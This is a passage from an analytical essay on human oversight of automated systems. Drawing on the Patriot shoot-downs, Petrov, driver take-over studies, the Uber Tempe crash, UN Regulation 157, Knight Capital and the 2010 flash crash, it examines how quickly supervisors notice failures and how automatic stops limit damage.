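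But no fully autonomous Patriot fought in the war, so the argument rests on a counterfactual. The human response to the shoot-downs is better documented, and it only partly supports Scharre. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to request approval, so Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. The batteries launched nothing more, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came.

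Humans did stop the failures, but the decisive correction came from a senior headquarters that restricted every battery at once, not from an operator who refused a bad target. Headquarters could have done the same with fully autonomous batteries, as long as it could still reach them or their crews could switch them off between periods of operation. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how long Scharre's hypothetical Patriot would have run before someone restricted it or switched it off.

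The pause between shots may also have helped less than it appears, because reviewers can't learn from a mistake they don't know about. Hawley has never believed that the crew knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. They had fired at what their system classified as a ballistic missile, and Scharre notes that Patriot had no way to detect that it had shot down a friendly aircraft.

The Defense Science Board's public summary doesn't include the most useful figure, which is how often crews rejected false targets, and the full report is classified. If crews rejected dozens, approval saved many aircraft, but if they accepted nearly every one, the system would have shot down about two aircraft without them. Scharre is probably right that a Patriot no one could reach would have been more dangerous, but the record doesn't show that the approval step kept the number of shoot-downs at two.

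### Why reviewers say yes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An Army investigation, which Scharre quotes, criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question". The Defense Science Board found that operators had been taught to trust the software. It thought such trust suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for a war in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties and Patriot faced nine ballistic missiles.

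Those figures show why even a very accurate machine needs a sceptical reviewer. Suppose that Patriot's computer mistook only one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would be right about 99.99% of friendly flights, yet over 41,000 flights it would raise about four false alarms. With nine real missiles, almost a third of its alarms would be false. (The real error rate per flight is unknown, and many batteries might see the same aircraft.)

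Patriot's engagements in the war also show why operators find it hard to stay sceptical. Of the 11 targets it engaged, nine were real missiles. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those nine engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. An operator who approved all 11 without checking would have been right 82% of the time, and would have learned of the two errors only after a disaster. She would also know that refusing to engage a real missile could kill the people she was protecting.

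Time pressure seems to make the bias worse. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington advocacy group, published *Hands on the Trigger*, a paper on human control of weapons. It cites a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings and a 2012 review by Kate Goddard and two colleagues in a medical informatics journal for the claim that people scrutinise a machine's recommendations less as the time available shrinks. ARI gives no sample sizes or error rates from either source, so the paper supports the direction of the effect but not its size. The size matters because the gate formula in the previous section depends heavily on how many errors the reviewer catches.

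Hawley's experience suggests that telling people to be sceptical is not enough. Before the war, Patriot training was largely what the Army's board called "rote drills", and crews earned certification by carrying out procedures correctly. Afterwards, the Army added oversight to the decisions before a launch and taught trainees how to question the system's identification of a target. Training did not get much longer, however, and crew members still moved on before they became proficient. In later tests of Patriot's software, incidents like those of 2003 still occurred, particularly when events departed from the script. These tests are closer to an experiment than the war was, but Hawley's account gives no failure rate.

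The same doubt applies to AI systems that now recommend targets. ARI describes press reports that US forces used Maven, a system that analyses images and other intelligence, in the war with Iran in 2026. Maven proposes targets and humans decide what to do with them, which is faster than human analysts could work alone. ARI says it is unclear whether the analysts can assess the recommendations properly. It also cites targeting errors in the same operations, but doesn't show that anyone approved a wrong recommendation from the AI, so the errors aren't yet evidence of automation bias.

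### When the check works

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system indicated that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to his superiors. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles and that the new computer system had probably made a mistake, so he reported a malfunction. The false alarm was caused by sunlight reflected off clouds, which Soviet satellites had registered as missile launches.

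Petrov could test the alarm against knowledge that did not come from the alarm system, because he knew what a real American attack would look like. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had no such independent check. Petrov also distrusted the computer and was willing to depart from procedure, while the Patriot crew followed theirs. Human approval is of little use if the rules already dictate the answer, because the human then repeats the machine's reasoning and adds a delay.

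Scharre uses Petrov as evidence for keeping a human in the loop. It's a strong case, but the warning system couldn't launch anything itself, and Petrov's superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows what they would have done. People also remember Petrov because the alarm was false. An officer who dismissed a real attack with the same reasoning would have made a terrible mistake, so a fair assessment of human approval has to count the good actions that reviewers block as well as the bad ones.

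The C-RAM system, which protects US bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds, requires a human to confirm each target before it fires. Its radars find and track incoming rounds, and its computer marks a "Do Not Engage Sector" around every friendly aircraft. An operator whom Scharre quotes describes the job as verifying that the target is a rocket or mortar and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The human presses a button to authorise the shot but doesn't aim the weapon.

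The Army designed C-RAM after the Patriot shoot-downs. The computer tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the operator has two narrow questions to answer. A mistake has to get past both the computer and the operator. The arrangement is sensible, but Scharre describes how it should work, not how often an operator has refused a target that the computer would have hit. And if the operator's view of friendly aircraft comes entirely from the computer that drew the protected sectors, an aircraft that the computer misses will have no protected sector and won't appear in the operator's view either.

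C-RAM shows that an operator can approve firing quickly enough to counter very fast threats when the question is simple and the operator is ready for it. Even so, many countries have similar defences that can switch to firing without approval, because a large attack could overwhelm the operator.

### Would five seconds be enough?

ARI proposes that Congress guarantee a human reviewer at least five seconds to decide before any autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission made it necessary, but would have to notify Congress. Defensive systems that can't tolerate any delay would be exempt. ARI also proposes that developers certify an AI system's reliability before the military buys it, and document the conditions in which it is likely to fail.

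The five-second figure comes from research on how quickly people understand a situation. According to ARI, people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal understanding, keep improving it until about seven seconds, and gain less from extra time after that. Its sources are a laboratory study of drivers of automated cars, by Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter, and a Canadian defence report on telling friends from enemies in combat. The driving study is weak support for a rule about weapons, because recognising what is on a road is a different task from deciding whether a computer has identified a radar track correctly. ARI calls five seconds the lower end of what is workable, and says that operators also need training and displays that show the basis for the machine's recommendation.

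ARI's proposed five-second minimum is too short by its own standard. ARI says that an operator can't process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes the difference between automatic and manual modes meaningless. Citing Hawley, it also says that the crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds. The British inquiry, which had access to American and British witness statements, put the time to decide at about a minute. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still approved the wrong target.

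More time would have helped them, but mainly because the aircraft would have turned and given the computer new evidence. Five seconds of looking at the same symbol, with still no IFF response, would have changed little. How much a delay helps depends on what the reviewer can learn during it.

In other situations, a few seconds are enough. Scharre recounts a mission over Serbia in April 1999 in which the weapons officer of an F-15E was steering a missile towards a suspected radar by watching the picture from the missile's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the missile into an empty field. The decision took at most nine seconds, but the officer had been guiding the weapon throughout and had a clear picture and a simple question to answer. Someone who turned to a screen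 only when an alert sounded would have needed much more time to understand the situation.

Five seconds to review the launch might also have saved the F/A-18. The tactical director didn't want to fire, so a separate request to approve the launch would probably have exposed the misunderstanding at once. A reviewer with only a few seconds can catch an action that nobody intended, but is much less likely to catch one that they have been led to believe is correct.

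Yet ARI's exemption for time-critical defence could remove the protection in its own main historical examples. A system defending against ballistic missiles shot down the F/A-18, and a battery defending itself shot down the Tornado. Both were time-critical defence, so the rule might not have covered them, depending on how Congress drew the exemption.

The proposal also leaves open what the weapon does if the operator doesn't respond. ARI says the rule would make semi-autonomous operation the norm, which implies that the weapon must wait for approval. But a veto window could satisfy a law that only required five seconds to pass before an engagement, and this would let the weapon fire while the operator was distracted.

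A minimum time for each decision also does not limit how many decisions one person has to make. At five seconds each, an operator could approve 12 targets a minute, or 720 an hour, without breaking the rule.

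## How quickly can a human supervisor notice a failure and step in?

A supervised machine keeps acting while its supervisor works out that something is wrong. Sometimes the machine alerts her. A car that can no longer detect the lane markings may sound a chime, and she knows at once that she has to take the wheel. In other cases the machine fails silently and she has to notice the problem herself. The thermostat with the stuck sensor, for example, went on displaying a plausible temperature.

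Most measurements of this delay come from cars, and nearly all involve drivers who received an alert or faced a staged emergency. They show how fast people act once they know they must, so they probably understate how long a silent failure lasts, perhaps by a lot.

### When the car asks the driver to take over

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. In each experiment, a car drove itself while the participant's hands were off the wheel and feet off the pedals. Take-over time was the time from the car's request, or from a critical event such as an obstacle ahead, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. In a minority of the experiments, the driver had to watch the road throughout (level 2 automation). In most, she could do something else until she had to take over (level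 3 and above). Nearly all the experiments used driving simulators, and only five used a real car.

The experiments produced 520 average take-over times, one for each group of drivers in each condition. The mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, but the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry.

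The standard deviation measures how much the averages differ between conditions, not how much individual drivers differ. But conditions with a longer average also tended to have a wider spread between drivers (correlation 0.82), so a distraction that slows the typical driver probably slows the slowest drivers even more.

To find out what affects take-over time, Zhang and colleagues first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment. This isolates the effect of a single factor, but only a few experiments tested each factor. They then looked for correlations across all the experiments, which uses far more data but can make it hard to separate the effects of factors that tend to occur together. Finally, they fitted a statistical model that combined both kinds of evidence. The estimates below are the model's, and give changes from a typical urgent take-over of 2.15 seconds, in which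 the driver hears an alert while doing a visual task with her hands free.

| Change | Within the same experiment | In the combined model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available, or less urgency | 1.35 s slower | 1.28 s slower |
| Holding a device | 1.33 s slower | 0.56 s slower |
| Doing a visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower | 0.20 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower (few studies) | 0.43 s slower |
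| An audible alert instead of a silent one | 1.41 s faster (few studies) | 0.51 s faster |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower (few studies) | Not included |
| Second take-over instead of first | 1.00 s faster | Not included |

The two methods agree well about urgency. For handheld devices and audible alerts, the model's estimates are less than half those of the other method, whose figure for alerts rests on five experiments at most. Still, a handheld phone fairly clearly delays drivers more than a screen on the dashboard. In a separate experiment, Zhang found that drivers took longer to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive the alert and think about it. *Non-driving-related tasks and drivers’ takeover time* (2024), a later meta-analysis of 42 papers, similarly found that tasks that occupy the eyes and mind lengthen take-over time, and lengthen it more if they also occupy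 the hands.

Practice may make the overall average too low for ordinary drivers. In 92 of the 129 experiments, the same people took part in several conditions, so many of the recorded take-overs came from drivers who had done one shortly before. A car owner who hasn't received a take-over request for months is more like a participant on the first attempt, and first attempts took about a second longer.

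### A fast response can be a bad one

Drivers took longer to take over when they had more time available. Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how quickly people can act from how quickly they choose to act. A driver who isn't rushed may check her mirrors and adjust her seating position first, so a long take-over time can reflect care. Very short times tend to occur in emergencies, and several experiments recorded fast but hazardous responses, with severe braking or steering.

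Take-over time also ends too early to show whether the driver has the car under control. Researchers often stop timing when she turns the wheel by two degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10%. She may do either before she understands what is happening around her, and the car may then swerve or slow for several more seconds before she steadies it.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give its driver to take over. This time budget is counted from the car's request. The recommended budgets in the experiments it lists range from five to 15 seconds, well above the average take-over time. In one experiment, drivers with budgets of three, seven, 11 and 15 seconds took over in 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds on average. Although take-over times levelled off at a little over three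 seconds, the recommended budget was 15 seconds. Drivers apparently benefit from having time left after they touch the controls.

Experiments most often give drivers seven seconds to take over, based on a 2013 study of distracted drivers. But according to that study, drivers had a poor grasp of the situation even with seven seconds. Estimates of how much time is enough differ partly because some studies measure crashes and others ask people how they felt. In one study, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. But a driver who gets a request well before she can see any reason for it may take it for a false alarm.

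Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 take-overs in real cars, reported by four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in Zhang's meta-analysis. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues warn manufacturers to take such differences into account before applying laboratory results. The gap may overstate how much faster drivers respond in real cars, because a driver who is watching for trouble will respond sooner than one who is reading, and a record of successful take-overs leaves out any failure that the driver didn't notice.

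### When nothing alerts the supervisor

When researchers compared both conditions in the same experiment, drivers responded 0.58 seconds faster with a take-over request than without one. In Zhang's meta-analysis, the mean response time is 2.75 seconds for conditions with a request and 2.40 seconds for those without, which account for only 34 of the 520 averages. Comparing these two means is misleading because the experiments without a request were mostly about level 2 automation, in which drivers had to keep their eyes on the road.

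Even the 34 averages don't really measure responses to silent failures. The drivers got no alert, but the experimenters staged an event that required action, such as an obstacle in the lane, and timed the response from the moment it appeared. Outside the laboratory, a car may misread its surroundings for some time before it does anything that looks odd to the driver. The averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. If nine drivers take over after 2.4 seconds and the tenth hits the obstacle without reacting, the published average is still 2.4 seconds. Zhang and colleagues say their results can't be used to estimate the likelihood of a crash, which depends on the slowest responses.

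A silent failure also makes it harder for the supervisor to decide whether to step in. A driver who hears a take-over request knows that the car can't handle the situation, but without one, a driver who sees a pedestrian ahead knows only that the car should brake soon, as it has every time before. Waiting to see whether it brakes uses up some of the time she has to respond, but if she always brakes first, she is hardly using the automation. Laboratory experiments that give a clear signal remove this decision, which may take longer than the response itself.

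### Losing track while watching

The way supervisors spend their time also makes them worse at their task. Situation awareness is a person's perception of what is around them, understanding of what it means and expectation of what will happen next. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. When it failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. Participants' awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept while working with the system.

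Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. Someone watching a program choose a route can follow each step without forming a clear picture of where she is, which she would need if she were choosing the steps herself. This suggests that a person can watch the display attentively throughout and still not be ready to take over.

Earlier experiments on flying found a similar effect. In 1979 and 1981, Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel reported that pilots who had been left out of the control task were slower to detect a change in how the controls behaved, and recovered less well, than pilots who had stayed in manual control. Each time pilots flying by hand moved the controls, they could check whether the system responded as usual, which an observer can't do.

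One possible remedy is to automate less. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels of automation as a way to keep operators involved and reduce these problems. Operators would take corrective action sooner, but the automation would save less labour than intended.

(Driving researchers often describe a driver who has stopped monitoring as "out of the loop", even if she is sitting behind the wheel. Scharre's "human out of the loop" refers to what the person is able to do, not to where her attention is.)

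Passive watching also leaves people free to look elsewhere, and eye-tracking studies generally find that drivers look at the road less as the car does more of the driving. A supervisor who looks away can't notice a failure until she looks back. The average wait depends mostly on her longest glances. If her glances away last $g_1, g_2, \dots$ seconds, and a failure begins at a random moment during one of them, the average time until she looks back is

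$$\frac{\sum g_i^2}{2\sum g_i}$$

Suppose she looks away ten times, nine times for one second and once for 11 seconds. The formula gives an average wait of 3.25 seconds, although her average glance lasts only two. This is because the long glance makes up 11 of the 20 seconds she spends looking away, so the failure is more likely than not to begin during it. The average wait is longer than the average take-over time in Zhang's meta-analysis. Without the long glance, it would be half a second.

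### Tempe: the supervisor looked up too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car belonging to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system. An operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and intervene if the system made a mistake. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

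The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of an established test route. It was travelling at 45 mph when a woman began to cross the road with her bicycle, away from any crosswalk.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The system detects the pedestrian |
| About 1 second | The operator looks back at the road |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator starts to steer left |
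| 0 | The car hits the pedestrian at 39 mph |

The system tracked the pedestrian until the crash but never classified her correctly or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, avoiding it would have taken more braking than Uber had designed the system to apply. Uber had also ruled out emergency braking just to soften an unavoidable impact, and relied on the operator to brake in that case. It had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing them.

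The operator had spent much of the trip looking down towards her phone. Tempe police counted 204 downward looks in video from inside the car. Once she looked up, she began to steer within about a second, much faster than the average driver in Zhang's meta-analysis. But if the failure began when the system first detected the pedestrian and misjudged her, about 4.6 of the 5.6 seconds had passed before the operator could notice anything.

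The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A rough calculation supports this. At a steady 45 mph, the car would cover about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds. Firm braking at 5 m/s² would stop it within about 40 metres, so an operator who braked within 3.6 seconds of the detection could have stopped in time. An operator with an average take-over time of 2.72 seconds would have had nearly a second to spare. One who took a second longer than average would still have hit the pedestrian, but at less than 12 mph.

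An operator who has to decide whether the car will brake by itself has little time to spare, though. If she gave it one second to react before responding herself, she would be slightly too late to stop. The calculation also assumes that she could see the pedestrian at night as soon as the sensors did.

The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people check a system too little when it usually works. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of its operators and a lack of adequate measures against complacency. Uber later made the Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking available while its own system was driving. That seems more dependable than telling operators to pay attention, because it helps even when they are distracted.

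### Three Mile Island: noticing was the quick part

According to Scharre, nearly all of the delay in correcting the failure at Three Mile Island was the time operators took to find two valves in the wrong position, one shut and the other stuck open.

| Stage | Time from the start | Share of the time to find the open valve |
|---|---|---|
| First response | 13 seconds | 0.2% |
| Shut valve found | 8 minutes | 6% |
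| Open valve found | 2 hours 20 minutes | 100% |

The operators reacted in 13 seconds, measured the way researchers measure a driver's take-over time. Reacting instantly would have shortened the search for the open valve by less than 0.2%. The operators needed to know the true positions of the two valves, which the indicator lights didn't show.

The operators stepped in quickly, but some of the actions they took before they understood the problem were wrong and did not correct the failure. The hazardous swerves in driving experiments are a smaller example of how a supervisor can meet every response-time target and still make matters worse.

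The two accidents differ partly in what a supervisor could do without knowing the cause. The operator in Tempe only had to brake, and didn't need to know why the software had misjudged the pedestrian. At Three Mile Island, no single action would have made the plant safe, because the core went on producing heat after the chain reaction had stopped, and the right action depended on where the cooling water was going. Better alerts and more attentive supervisors help most in tasks with a simple action that is nearly always safe. In other tasks, instruments that reveal the cause may save far more time.

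### Ten seconds, then the car stops

One way to deal with slow or inattentive supervisors is to make the machine safe even when they don't respond. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) takes this approach for automated lane-keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The driver can do other things until the car issues a take-over request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The current series of amendments came into force in January 2023 and raised the maximum speed from 60 to 130 km/h.

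The car must issue the demand to take over with a visual signal and either a sound or a vibration. In the meantime, it must keep driving and switch off any entertainment on its built-in screens. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include a vibration or another signal the driver can feel. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the demand started. After a severe failure of the car or the system, the manoeuvre may begin immediately. The car slows down, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared, turns on its hazard lights and stops. The driver can take over at any point before it stops.

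The ten-second rule seems to be unchanged. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements, and the summaries mention no change to the rule. In September 2026 a UN working party supported a further proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs says concerns the manufacturer's safety management system. The United Nations (2020) has kept a status record since the regulation was adopted, with notices of amendments up to January 2026. It lists 57 parties, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom but not the United States.

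Ten seconds should be enough for most drivers, though not all, to make a first response. It is nearly four times the average take-over time in Zhang's meta-analysis and is in the middle of the time budgets that Liang and colleagues list. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times followed a lognormal curve, as data with a long tail of slow responses often do, about one driver in 80 would need more than ten seconds, and about one in 12 would need more than seven. These figures are only for the first input, so a smaller share of drivers would have fully regained control within ten seconds.

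A driver who misses the deadline doesn't necessarily crash, because the car stops by itself. At 130 km/h, it travels about 360 metres in ten seconds, then needs about nine seconds and 160 metres to brake to a standstill. It keeps steering and monitoring the traffic throughout. If the driver has fallen asleep, the journey therefore stops, as with a gate, whereas a failure in an ordinary level 2 car would continue while its supervisor slept, as with a switch.

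The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available, using signs such as blinking and deliberate head movements. At least two signs must have confirmed this within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise, the car warns the driver, and if the warning goes on for 15 seconds, it issues a transition demand. A driver who dozed off just after the last confirmation could be asleep for about 55 seconds before the car began to stop. That delay is tolerable while the automation works properly, but it would be far too long if the driver were the main protection against the automation's mistakes.

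Under the regulation, the car must brake or swerve by itself if a collision is imminent, since a request that gives the driver ten seconds to take over is useless when an obstacle is three seconds away. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must prompt the driver early enough that it can still stop before reaching it if the driver doesn't respond.

All of these protections depend on the car detecting the problem. The regulation requires continuous self-checks and an immediate transition demand when they detect a significant failure. But a system that misclassifies an object, as Uber's did, may pass its self-checks and fail to predict a collision. The car would then issue no transition demand, so the driver, who may be reading, would not get the ten seconds to take over.

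## What happens when the machine acts faster than its supervisor?

The operator in Tempe had 5.6 seconds between the car's first detection of the pedestrian and the crash. When a trading system at the American brokerage Knight Capital failed in August 2012, it made an average of more than 8,000 unwanted trades every 5.6 seconds. Its supervisors were at work, could see that something was wrong and had the power to disconnect it, but it ran for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

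Scharre writes that humans supervise the stock market only "in principle", because trading programs can do so much damage before anyone corrects them. He compares the supervisors to an inattentive driver in a self-driving car on a highway. But a fast machine can be fully autonomous over seconds and supervised over minutes. Knight's first thousand bad trades took less than a second at the average rate, too fast for anyone to stop, but someone could have stopped most of the four million that followed.

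### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

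In late July 2012, Knight was installing new code on SMARS for a program that the New York Stock Exchange was about to launch. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function afterwards. If anything switched Power Peg on again, it would send orders without limit.

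SMARS ran on eight servers, and a technician failed to copy the new code to one of them. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. The first arrived almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30, and fixing the fault before the opening would have cost almost nothing.

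Once the market opened, seven servers worked properly and the eighth ran Power Peg. Senior staff quickly noticed large positions building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems couldn't match to a customer's order. But their monitoring tool gave no alerts, didn't display the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff couldn't quickly tell which system the positions were coming from.

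The technology team looked for the cause while SMARS went on trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse by activating Power Peg on those servers as well, although undoing a recent change is often a sensible response to a new fault. By the end, SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks.

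As at Three Mile Island, Knight's staff noticed the trouble early, spent most of the time looking for the cause and made things worse. Unlike the plant's operators, they had a simple option that didn't require knowing the cause, which was to disconnect SMARS from the market. The SEC concluded that they had needed clear guidance on when to do so.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Disconnecting SMARS after two minutes would have limited the loss to about $20 million. A supervisor as quick as the average driver in Zhang's meta-analysis would have let through some 4,000 bad trades but kept the loss under $500,000. These figures assume that the loss grew steadily, which is only roughly true. Still, they suggest that most of the damage came from the long delay before anyone disconnected the system, and only a small part from the machine's speed.

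Stopping SMARS didn't end the harm either. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had sold short (sold without owning) another $3.15 billion. Other investors had traded at distorted prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight later agreed to pay $12 million to settle the charges, according to the SEC (2013).

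### The flash crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5% to 6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, jointly investigated the crash and published *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* that September. The timeline comes from the report's executive summary, reproduced in Can Turtles Fly's blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010).

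The crash began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Prices had already been falling because of the European debt crisis, and buyers were scarce.

| Time (New York) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 pm | A mutual fund's program starts to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-Mini falls about 3% in four minutes |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade over 27,000 contracts, and the price falls another 1.7% |
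| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then begins to recover |
| About 2:51 | The fund's program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most individual shares are back at normal prices |

The fund had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. An earlier sale of as many contracts, which combined manual trading with other methods, had taken the fund more than five hours. This one took 20 minutes, because volume was a poor guide to demand. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell rapidly, were passing the same contracts back and forth. In the 14 seconds before the pause, they traded 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. A burst like that would lead a program set to 9% to sell roughly 2,400 more contracts in the next minute.

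It's hard to say whose machine failed. The fund's program followed its settings, and the high-frequency programs may have too. *The Flash Crash*, a study based on the exchange's detailed trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded as they had on the previous three days. They may still have made it worse, because behaviour that is harmless on an ordinary day could do harm when offers to buy have shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level, as they had by 2:45.

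The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), disputed the emphasis on the fund. It said the fund made less than 5% of all sales in the three and a half minutes of steepest decline, and made more than half of its own sales while prices were rising. The regulators' figures are consistent with this, since they show that the program had sold about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by 2:45. The disagreement is partly about what to compare the fund with. Its share of all sales was small because high-frequency traders sold so much, but they also bought nearly as much. Among longer-term investors who were selling on balance, the fund accounted for roughly 40% of net sales between 2:32 and 2:45. CME also had an interest in showing that its market had worked properly.

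The argument continued for years. Scharre recounts that in April 2015 the US Justice Department charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and the CFTC's head of enforcement called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for an order imbalance that had contributed to the crash. Scharre thinks several causes probably combined.

If experts were still arguing about the cause five years later, no supervisor could have identified it in the four and a half minutes of steep decline. The automatic pause didn't require anyone to know the cause. CME says the pause let traders enter, change and cancel orders, which brought buyers back. Slides from the SEC (2010) also date the start of the rebound to the pause. Prices might have recovered anyway, and one case can't prove that the pause caused the rebound, but the timing is consistent with it.

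### When the stop does the damage

The pause didn't protect individual shares. As prices plunged, many trading firms' systems stopped automatically, as designed, so that staff could assess the situation before resuming. Staff had to work out whether the prices were real, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't heard about. Many firms withdrew altogether. Some went back to trading by hand but could handle only a few of their usual shares, because volume had risen nearly tenfold.

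With so few firms left to buy, some orders to sell at any available price met only "stub quotes", offers at absurd prices that firms post because a rule requires them to always quote a price. Some shares changed hands for a penny and others for $100,000. It probably made sense for each firm to stop trading, but with so many stopping, the market was left without enough buyers.

The exchanges' own safeguards may have had a similar effect. Euromoney's *FX comment* describes the regulators' early hypothesis that the New York Stock Exchange made matters worse by slowing trading in falling shares when other exchanges did not. A pause is meant to give buyers time to arrive, but it may do little for the whole market if trading continues elsewhere.

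People could undo some of this harm. After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel all trades made at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 level, more than 20,000 in total. The rule did not cover trades with smaller price differences.

### What automatic stops can and can't catch

Engineers and regulators use several kinds of automatic stop, which differ in what they measure.

| Type of stop | What it measures | How fast it acts | What it misses |
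|---|---|---|---|
| Price-triggered halt | How far a price has moved in a short period | As soon as the price crosses the threshold, so after some damage | A faulty program that doesn't move any one price far enough |
| Pre-trade limit | The price and size of an order, or the firm's total exposure | Before the order reaches the market | Orders that look normal individually, and orders created after the check |
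| Kill switch | Nothing if a person operates it; losses or some other limit if it is automatic | As fast as the person decides, or once the limit is crossed | A failure that nobody recognises, or that hasn't yet reached the limit |

After the flash crash, the SEC approved price-triggered halts for individual shares. The original rule stopped trading in a share for five minutes across all US markets if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Covering every market kept trading from simply moving elsewhere. But the threshold was fairly high. On the day of the crash, SPY, a large fund that tracks the S&P 500, fell just over 6% in the four and a half minutes before the pause, too little to trigger a halt.

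A price halt also does little to stop a firm like Knight, whose faulty orders were spread over 154 stocks. If one stock had been halted, SMARS would have kept trading the others.

Pre-trade limits act on the firm's own orders instead. An SEC rule adopted in November 2010, and already in force when Knight failed, requires brokers to block orders that are clearly erroneous or would exceed a preset limit on the firm's credit or capital. Knight did check orders, but mostly before they reached SMARS, when the 212 customer orders still looked normal. It also blocked orders priced more than 9.5% away from the market, but not those that arrived before the opening, as the 212 had. The SEC suggested comparing the orders that entered SMARS with those that left it. That would have revealed the fault almost at once, since SMARS was sending out millions of orders after receiving a few hundred.

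A kill switch shuts down a whole system or cuts it off from the market. Knight had automatic shutdowns that stopped some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had none for SMARS. Even an automatic kill switch can act late if it is triggered by losses, because a firm can build up an enormous position before the price moves against it.

### Who decides when to stop?

Someone still has to choose the threshold for an automatic stop. People make this decision before a failure rather than during it, so they can think for as long as they like but don't know what the failure will look like.

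Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted trades piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. The final position was about $6.65 billion, counting purchases and short sales. If it had grown steadily from zero, it would have passed the limit in less than a second. In the earlier formula for damage, a working limit would have lowered $M$, the number of wrong actions the machine can still take, so the supervisors' reaction time would hardly have mattered.

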